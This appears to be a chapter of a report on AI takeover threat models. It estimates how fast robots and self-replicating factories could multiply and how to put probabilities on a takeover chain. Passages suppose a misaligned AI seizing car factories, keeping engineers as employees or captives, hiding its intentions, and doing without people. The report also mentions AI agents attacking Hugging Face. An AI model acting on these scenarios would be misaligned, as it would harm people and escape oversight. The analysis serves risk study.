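In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team that included Robert Freitas, who later calculated the limits on gray goo, designed a factory that would copy itself from lunar soil. Robots from a 100-ton "seed" landed on the Moon would spend a year paving a site with melted soil, unpacking the machinery and putting up a roof of solar cells. Mining robots would then dig up soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts. The factory would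 produce its own mass in machinery every year.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that 100 tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, and that one year was a trial value. They then checked that rough estimates of the machinery and power were consistent with both figures. The team did not derive either figure from a physical limit.

Suppose each factory builds one copy of itself a year after the initial year of setting up. After ten years there are 2^9 = 512 factories, making about 51,000 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary also considered a faster arrangement, in which all the existing factories work together on the next one. When n factories share the work, the next takes 1/n of a year, so the time needed to reach N factories is

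T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N

In ten years this gives about 12,000 factories and over a million tons a year. In 18 years output reaches about 4 billion tons a year, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. Each new factory starts helping to build more as soon as it is ready, which cuts the doubling time from a year to about eight months. Over 18 years, the shorter doubling time makes the final output about 300 times larger.

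*Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, updates the idea by proposing a seed of only 10 tonnes, which would grow to 100 tonnes before it began to copy itself. Nobody has built either kind of factory.

### Vitamin parts

The NASA team used the word "closure" for a factory's ability to supply everything it needs to copy itself. Earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves had found that 90 to 96 percent closure was possible. The remaining 4 to 10 percent, which engineers called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth. These would be light but hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

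Getting the last few percent of the raw materials is hard too. The lunar design used only 18 chemical elements. It could get more than 90 percent of what it needed by processing at most 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery, but it would have to process 45 kilograms to get everything. A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would have to process nearly 3,000 kilograms, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon.

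A factory that imports 5 percent of its mass can grow only as fast as its suppliers allow. At 4 billion tons a year, it would need 200 million tons of imported parts. In a takeover, the most obvious part the robots would have to import is the computer chip, and chipmakers could stop the robots from multiplying by refusing to sell chips. World industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, with human help, but Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

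Robots have helped to make other robots for decades. In 1980, the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make other robots, with only 100 people to supervise them. The plant did not set off runaway growth, because the robots did only a few steps in a process that still relied on outside suppliers, human workers and paying customers.

### Robot production today

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated current production for the research group Epoch AI.

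| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from a tiny base. Most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, and people buy them mainly for research or marketing. If the trend continued, factories would be making about 75 million a year by 2031, though Denain and Rivière consider this much more speculative than their projections for other robots.

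Suppose that an AI starts with 10,000 capable robots and wants a billion. It needs 100,000 times as many, which takes

log2(100,000) ≈ 17 doublings.

At one doubling a year, this takes 17 years. At one every three months, it takes a little over four.

The fastest growth in Denain and Rivière's historical examples comes from the Second World War. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months, and tank production grew 4.5-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months. Doubling every three months would mean growing 16-fold a year, far faster than any of these. But people ran all those factories and had to train each new worker, whereas software that can operate one robot can operate the next as soon as it leaves the factory.

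### Converted car factories

The AI in *AI 2027* gets its first robots from existing industry. Kokotajlo explained why in his 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The world already makes millions of cars a year from much the same materials and kinds of components as robots. A rich company with a superintelligence could therefore buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots.

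By Denain and Rivière's figures, car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, and they expect robot factories to make about 0.09 humanoids. A converted factory would make about nine robots for every ten cars it used to. The world produces about 90 million cars and trucks a year, so converting a tenth of the factories would yield roughly 8 million robots a year. Completely refitting an American car plant can take as little as six to ten months.

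The factories would also need enough precision reducers, the scarcest component. These gear units turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, so current production could supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, with none left for other uses. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière expect production to rise quickly if demand does.

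They also considered what would happen if demand for robots suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but would exceed 15 million only if things went unusually well. In *AI 2027*, robots can run the whole economy by about that time. Billions of people do physical work, so humans would still do most of it even if 10 million new robots were built each year.

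Kokotajlo can reply that the estimate assumes ordinary human managers and leaves out how robots could help build more robots. He expects a superintelligence to organise production much better than people did in wartime. For an upper limit on later growth, he points to grass, which doubles every few weeks, and algae, which double every few hours, and argues that a robot economy should in principle be able to double as fast. But a robot economy would first have to build facilities such as steelworks, whereas grass grows where it stands from air, water and a little soil.

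The early doublings could still be quick, because robot makers can use steel, gears and buildings that other industries have already paid for. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year in 2025 to 10 million in 2030 would take about nine doublings, or one every six and a half months on average. Once the robot makers had used up this spare capacity, they could grow only as fast as the mines, power stations and machine-tool makers that supply them.

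### How fast a whole economy could double

Several researchers have estimated how fast all of these industries could grow together. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect robots that make more robots to set off rapid growth, though later and more slowly than AIs that make better AIs. One reason is that robot technology improves more slowly, with its efficiency doubling perhaps every one to four years by their estimate, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. The other is that building a robot takes longer than improving a program.

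Davidson and Hadshar's work points to a doubling time of about a year under full automation, as does a more detailed calculation by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from official tables of what about 400 American industries bought from one another in 2017. He adds how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. Von Neumann, as it happens, also worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. For a single kind of machine, the rate is

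g = new machinery made in a year / machinery already in use

where the new machinery is what remains after replacing everything worn out or used up. If $100 worth of machinery makes another $70 worth a year, g is 0.7. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about one year.

Real economies grow much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces old equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless without workers to staff them, but robots would remove that limit.

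Binder's full calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds complications one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, and each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night, with normal stoppages | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The economy has to build its robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
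| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to deliver | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

These figures assume no new technology apart from the AI and robots that replace workers. In a later part of the series, Binder allows for better production methods, and his central estimate falls to between four and eight months. The last row of the table might also not apply to a misaligned AI, which would have no reason of its own to let people consume anything.

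The rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, while today's has too many restaurants and too few machine-tool makers. Binder expects the shift to take several years, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. As part four explains, energy limits growth more than any other sector with current technology, because power equipment takes the longest to produce enough to replace itself.

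In the comments on the first part, one reader argued that advanced chips could be the real bottleneck, because chip-making is extremely complex and new factories take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so it could invest far more in making them. He acknowledged that he had not studied this in detail and that a larger category in his data might hide the problem. This gap matters because microelectronics were also among the suggested vitamin parts for space factories.

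Another reader asked who would buy the goods if production kept doubling. The reply was that someone building automated factories on an alien planet wouldn't need the local animals as customers. An AI that wanted the factories for itself wouldn't need human customers either.

Binder's data show how fast industry could grow if robots could do the work, but they aren't evidence that robots can, because the data come from factories that people ran.

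### The time needed to move materials

Kaveh doubts that an AI could build a machine civilisation quickly, because moving enough material around the world takes a long time. Hotz makes the same point with the example of a three-week boat trip from China.

The robots themselves would need little material. A billion 60-kilogram humanoids would weigh 60 million tonnes, while the world makes nearly 2 billion tonnes of steel a year. Most of the material would go into the mines, factories and power stations needed to make and run them.

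Slow transport also limits growth less than it might seem to, because shipments overlap. If a boat leaves every day, one also arrives every day, even though each spends three weeks at sea. The delay still slows growth because the cargo produces nothing while it waits. Binder's table accounts for this by assuming average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. In a harsher case, he assumes six months for equipment and two years for buildings. Before he adds the higher costs of mining and energy, the doubling time rises from about 0.9 years with no delay to 1.5 years.

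Kaveh is therefore probably wrong if he means that freight would prevent rapid growth, but he has a good point about any plan with a deadline. At one doubling every 1.2 years, an economy grows less than sixfold in three years. An AI in a hurry would have to rely mostly on existing factories, and people would notice it taking over those factories unless they had agreed to it.

### When could AI do without people?

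How fast machines could multiply is a separate question from whether they could do so without humans. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. In Planned Obsolescence, she stressed that ability alone would not make an AI self-sufficient. An AI might know how to run a power grid, but if people were still doing the physical work when they died, it might not be able to build robots before the power failed.

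She thought AI could become self-sufficient within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten, by early 2036. In the exchange published by the magazine Asterisk, Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

Their forecasts differ partly because they have different technologies in mind. Lee has reported on self-driving cars and on small robots that deliver lunches along pavements. Six years before the conversation, the delivery robots seemed to work well and he expected to see them everywhere. The company behind them has since grown much larger, but the robots are still not everywhere. He doesn't know exactly why, but suspects a combination of repairs, human labour and low profits. Cotra expects general intelligence to solve many such problems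 at once, just as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how much of the delay comes from the robots' bodies rather than the AI that controls them. Cotra thinks the AI is the bigger limitation. If she is right, a better model could make thousands of existing robots useful very quickly.

### Hands, repairs and know-how

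Lee doubts that today's robot bodies, especially their hands, are good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, which would leave an AI with little to learn from.

But robots may not need hands as good as a human's. Binder points out that people with split-hook artificial arms, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. A factory built for robots could attach tools directly to their arms. Lee himself suggested that machines could have bigger knobs, and thought that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands would still be very useful. Simpler hands would also be quicker to produce. Tesla's current robot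 has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and if many companies copied this, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

Lee is more worried about repair. If each robot builds b new robots a year and lasts L years, the population grows at the rate

g = b − 1/L

A robot that builds two others a year must last more than six months for the population to grow. One that lasts a week would have to build 52 a year just to replace itself.

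In Binder's model, making robots and computers ten times as expensive raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years when factories run as they do now. Robots that wore out ten times as fast as he assumes would lengthen it by no more than that. But a robot that lasted a week instead of five years would wear out 260 times as fast, far outside the range he tested. Whether repair slows growth or prevents it therefore depends on how long robots last in real factories, and few humanoids have done enough useful work for anyone to know.

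Chip factories also depend on workers' unwritten (tacit) knowledge. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people know which settings keep a particular machine working.

Cotra answered that AI companies badly need more chips, so they have a strong reason to train AIs to do this work while the experts are still there to learn from. She added that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what it was missing by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Lee agreed that more chip factories would be profitable, but was less sure that replacing their workers would be, since he thought most of the routine work was probably automated already.

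Lee's example is a harder test than a planned takeover would be. An AI that could choose when to act wouldn't have to lose the engineers before learning from them. It could keep them at work for years, as employees or captives, and become independent only when it no longer needed them.

### The last few jobs

Binder argues that a few jobs that only humans can do would hardly slow growth. If robots took over 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers they replaced could move to the twentieth, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That is more than four doublings, which might be enough time to automate the last task. Mining, one of Lee's examples of work that is hard to automate fully, is only about 1 percent of output in Binder's data, so even a large increase in its cost would have little effect.

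This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't show that machines could run an economy without people. An economy that is 95 percent automated may produce 20 times as much as before and still stop if the remaining workers walk out. A mine's share of output is also a poor measure of how much depends on it, because a factory that needs copper stops when the copper runs out.

Lee expects humans to keep such jobs for a long time because of cost. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and can do most of a job if a person brings it the parts. Companies may therefore automate 95 to 99 percent of a task and see no reason to go further. Rapid production of humanoids that could do the rest would suggest he was wrong. Cotra would look for a steady fall in the number of people who work to supply chips and power, whether or not the machines that replace them look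 human.

Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted them. Lee thinks AIs could run a society of obedient humans with earpieces at least a decade before they could do without humans. Cotra says that once AIs needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced or willing helpers would matter much more in takeover scenarios.

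## Putting a probability on the whole chain

A takeover of the kind Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe needs every link to hold, from a misaligned superintelligence to a lead that humans cannot overcome. Critics such as Steckler argue that the AI's chances shrink with each obstacle. Suppose that each of the six links has an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The chance that all six hold is

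0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

Someone who finds every link likely should therefore still expect at least one to fail. If each link has a 50 percent chance of holding, the whole chain has less than a 2 percent chance. Critics often assign low probabilities to the physical links because they are thinking of projects like the American F-35 fighter, which took about 15 years to get from first design to large-scale production.

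Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier links have held. People who take the scenarios seriously reply that an AI may have several routes to control, that the links tend to hold or fail together, and that people set each probability too low.

### Several routes

If three independent routes each had a 26 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is

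1 − (1 − 0.26)^3 ≈ 0.60

The researcher Kaj Sotala argues in detail in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) that there are many routes to catastrophe. They differ in at what point an AI turns against humanity, how it becomes dangerously capable, how it gains autonomy and how many AIs there are. An earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), lists four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage. An AI might suddenly get far more computing power, make itself faster or redesign itself, or AIs might gradually take over so much of the economy that people hand them control. These can combine, since an AI that gained power slowly might then find a way to gain much more.

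Sotala adds that an AI could cause a catastrophe with only a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten society but not to rule it. This lower threshold makes catastrophe more likely than takeover without raising the probability of takeover.

Extra routes help the AI less when they share links. The table keeps every link at 80 percent.

| What three six-link routes have in common | Chance that at least one works |
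|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| The first two links | 51% |
| Every link but one | 33% |

Nearly all the routes in this report share the first two links, which are that a superintelligence is misaligned and that it seeks resources. If each link has a probability of 80 percent, the combined probability of those routes can't exceed 64 percent, however many there are. The lower-bound argument adds routes that no human has thought of, but they have the same limit.

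A long list of routes can also mislead. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a 1 percent chance. Someone reluctant to give any of them less than 5 percent will get a total of at least 50 percent instead of 10. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* notes that people rarely do this sum. They are more likely to call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough, and leave the overestimate implicit.

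### Links that hold or fail together

An AI that can break into well-defended computers is probably also good at planning and persuasion, so success at one link is usually a reason to expect success at the next. Suppose that takeover is either easy or hard, and we think the two equally likely. If it is easy, each link has a 98 percent chance of holding. If it is hard, each has a 62 percent chance. The average is still 80 percent, but the chance that the whole chain holds is now

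½ × 0.98^6 + ½ × 0.62^6 ≈ 0.47

which is nearly twice the original figure. If all the links always held or failed together, the chain would be as likely as any single link, at 80 percent.

The same uncertainty means that extra routes add less to the chance of takeover, because if one route is hard, the others probably are too. With three routes of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 58 percent. Treating them as independent, with a 47 percent chance each, would give 85 percent. Assuming independence therefore leads us to underestimate the chance of takeover when we multiply links and overestimate it when we combine routes.

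Success at one link can also make the next one harder. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and hiring thousands of people makes it harder for an AI to keep its secret. If this effect is strong enough, the chance of the whole chain could be below 26 percent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall, but Trump won. When Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast in *The multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74 percent chance of passing the last two, compared with the 25 percent implied by Silver's estimates.

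Yudkowsky thinks that people who reason this way can make three mistakes. They don't adjust their estimates for later stages to assume that the earlier ones succeeded. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. And they avoid giving any stage a probability close to 100 percent, so splitting an event into enough stages will make it look unlikely.

The third mistake can change the result a lot. If each of the six links deserved 95 percent, the whole chain would have a 74 percent chance. A cautious person who gave each link 80 percent would get 26 percent, or 7 percent if the same chain were split into 12 links and each still got 80 percent.

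One bad forecast does not discredit the method, since things with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's more extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman answered that he had already accounted for the earlier stages in his numbers and that he knew of no other path nearly as likely. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. One reader thought Yudkowsky still had a point, because Kaufman had about 30 stages and nobody can properly imagine being surprised that many times.

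Yudkowsky's first point applies well to some links of the takeover chain. If an AI had already gained money, computers and helpers without anyone stopping it, we would have learned that it was very capable or that people were very careless, and either would be a reason to raise the odds of the later links. But an AI's success at making money would not be evidence about whether the laws of physics allow a diamondoid replicator.

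### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made one of the best-known such estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that can plan, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. He estimated the probability that each premise of his argument would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did.

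| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
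| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

He had anticipated the complaint about stages, so he also tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He doubted that this removed much bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The result depended much more on the probabilities he assigned than on the number of premises. When he tried low and high values, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

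Carlsmith thought the total was slightly too low, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. He also thought it might be too high, because very specific visions of the future tend to be wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

Most of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe falls under Carlsmith's fifth premise. Someone who gave 80 percent to each of the last four links (money and computers, human helpers, self-replicating machines and a decisive lead) would get 41 percent for all four, almost exactly his figure. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because he assumes AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by that stage, and he counts the effects of many AIs together.

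Companies are now building AI agents and competing to sell them, so a reader in 2026 might consider Carlsmith's first two premises settled. Multiplying the probabilities of the other four then gives about 10 percent, but that reader should reconsider those as well. The OpenAI agents' behaviour is a reason to raise the probability of the third premise. Its effect on the fourth is less clear, because Carlsmith expected warnings of this kind and thought people might respond to them in time.

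### What would have to go right

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research that would make it so
- extremely powerful AIs have goals that give them no reason to destroy us
- people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does want to destroy us

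Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. It rises to about 66 percent if each has a 10 percent chance of working, and falls to 0.01 percent if each has a 90 percent chance.

Cappelen and colleagues think that 90 percent is far too optimistic. Huge amounts of money and talent are going into AI, and a ban would need countries to agree to give up something that each of them wants. AIs would compete with people for resources and might resist being controlled. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for the few thousand years they consider. A 0.1 percent chance of failure each year gives a 63 percent chance of at least one failure over a thousand years. They conclude that the risk of destruction is significant, at least 5 percent or so.

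The survival-story method requires optimists to explain what would save us, which is useful because criticising a takeover story is easier than defending a survival story. But it still multiplies probabilities, so each added survival story lowers the estimated chance of destruction. A fifth story with a 50 percent chance of being true would halve the moderate estimate to about 3 percent.

The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes such a story in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. Many powerful AIs might keep one another in check, even if none of them was on our side. Since Cappelen and colleagues may have missed other stories too, Dung treats their result as an upper bound on the risk. Estimates like Carlsmith's are lower bounds, because they may miss ways for things to go wrong. Dung suggests using both, because if the lower bound came out above the upper bound, at least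 one of them would have to be wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You might list illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels as reasons the friend would stay away. There could be some other reason, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away because of that one.

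One combination of views fails Dung's test. Carlsmith's revised estimate is over 10 percent, while assigning 50 percent to each survival story gives 6 percent. Somebody who accepted both would have a lower bound above their upper bound, even though Carlsmith's estimate covers only the period to 2070 and the other covers thousands of years. Different definitions might explain part of the gap, because Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not an AI government that leaves people fairly free in their private lives.

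Choosing 50 percent because one has no idea can also be a mistake. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the probability of destruction for someone this uncertain is higher than it first appears, because of how the layers of protection are related. Suppose, for example, that all four protections have the same reliability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The average chance that all four fail is then 20 percent, not the 6 percent that results from setting each at 50, because the worst cases raise the average more than the best cases lower it.

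### Surveys of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median answer of 62 percent among the experts and 70 percent among the superforecasters. An industrial accident or a cyberattack by criminals could qualify, so a forecaster could answer 70 percent and still consider takeover impossible.

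An older and larger survey, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), covered outcomes closer to takeover. Katja Grace led this 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Forty percent thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5 percent. Other respondents were asked only about cases where humans failed to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. Those cases are a subset of the outcomes in the first question and cannot be more likely, so the wording must have affected the answers.

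Even careful surveys can be misreported. The institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, reported the answers to one question as probabilities of the events. The question had asked panellists to predict what the panel itself would later conclude. The institute corrected the report after readers noticed the error.

Discussion does not seem to bring people much closer to agreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues assembled 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, some AI specialists and others general forecasters. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. After months of work, the two sides were still far apart.

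### Where the disagreement lies

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of such disagreements in Lex Fridman's podcast interviews. They used language models to break each speaker's argument into premises, and found 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both considered extinction unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

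LeCun, the optimist, reached his conclusion by three parallel arguments, while Yampolskiy relied on a single argument with many parts. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. The higher number does not make them less probable, because many of the premises were undisputed facts. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the arguments they give in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

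People can also arrive at the same total for different reasons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides experts into three camps. One expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everyone else, and another expects superintelligence to escape human control. These two largely agree about how powerful AI will become but disagree about whether its makers can control it. The third expects AI to replace much human work without giving anyone the means to defeat everyone else.

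Two people might both put the probability of takeover at 5 percent for different reasons. One expects developers to control their AIs, while the other thinks robots will depend on people for generations. The attack on Hugging Face should worry the first person much more than the second. The second should worry more about a factory where robots built and repaired other robots without human help.

### Using the numbers

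Breaking an estimate into parts can show which questions matter most, even if nobody trusts the total. If Carlsmith became certain of his third or fifth premise, his estimate would be two and a half times as high. Becoming certain of the sixth would make it only about 1.05 times as high. Research on whether developers can control AI, or on how far a misaligned AI could get, could therefore change his result much more than a debate about how bad it would be for humans to lose power.

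The overall probability is almost impossible to check. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 1 percent and another puts it at 40 percent. If 2070 arrives without a catastrophe, the first person will have given that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second 60 percent, so the result favours the first by a factor of only 1.65. Forecasters can build a record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but a good record on those does not show that they can judge the probability of an event that has never happened.

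*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that experts disagree about both the values of the important numbers and the structure of the scenarios that use them. This disagreement makes existing analyses hard to use for setting limits on acceptable risk or choosing between policies.

Very high and very low estimates both require a great deal of confidence. To reach a 90 percent chance of takeover through the six links, a person would have to give the links an average probability of more than 98 percent. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of destruction would require being 90 percent sure of each of the four survival stories, even after all the earlier ones had failed. Rendall and colleagues report that Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it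 poses none.
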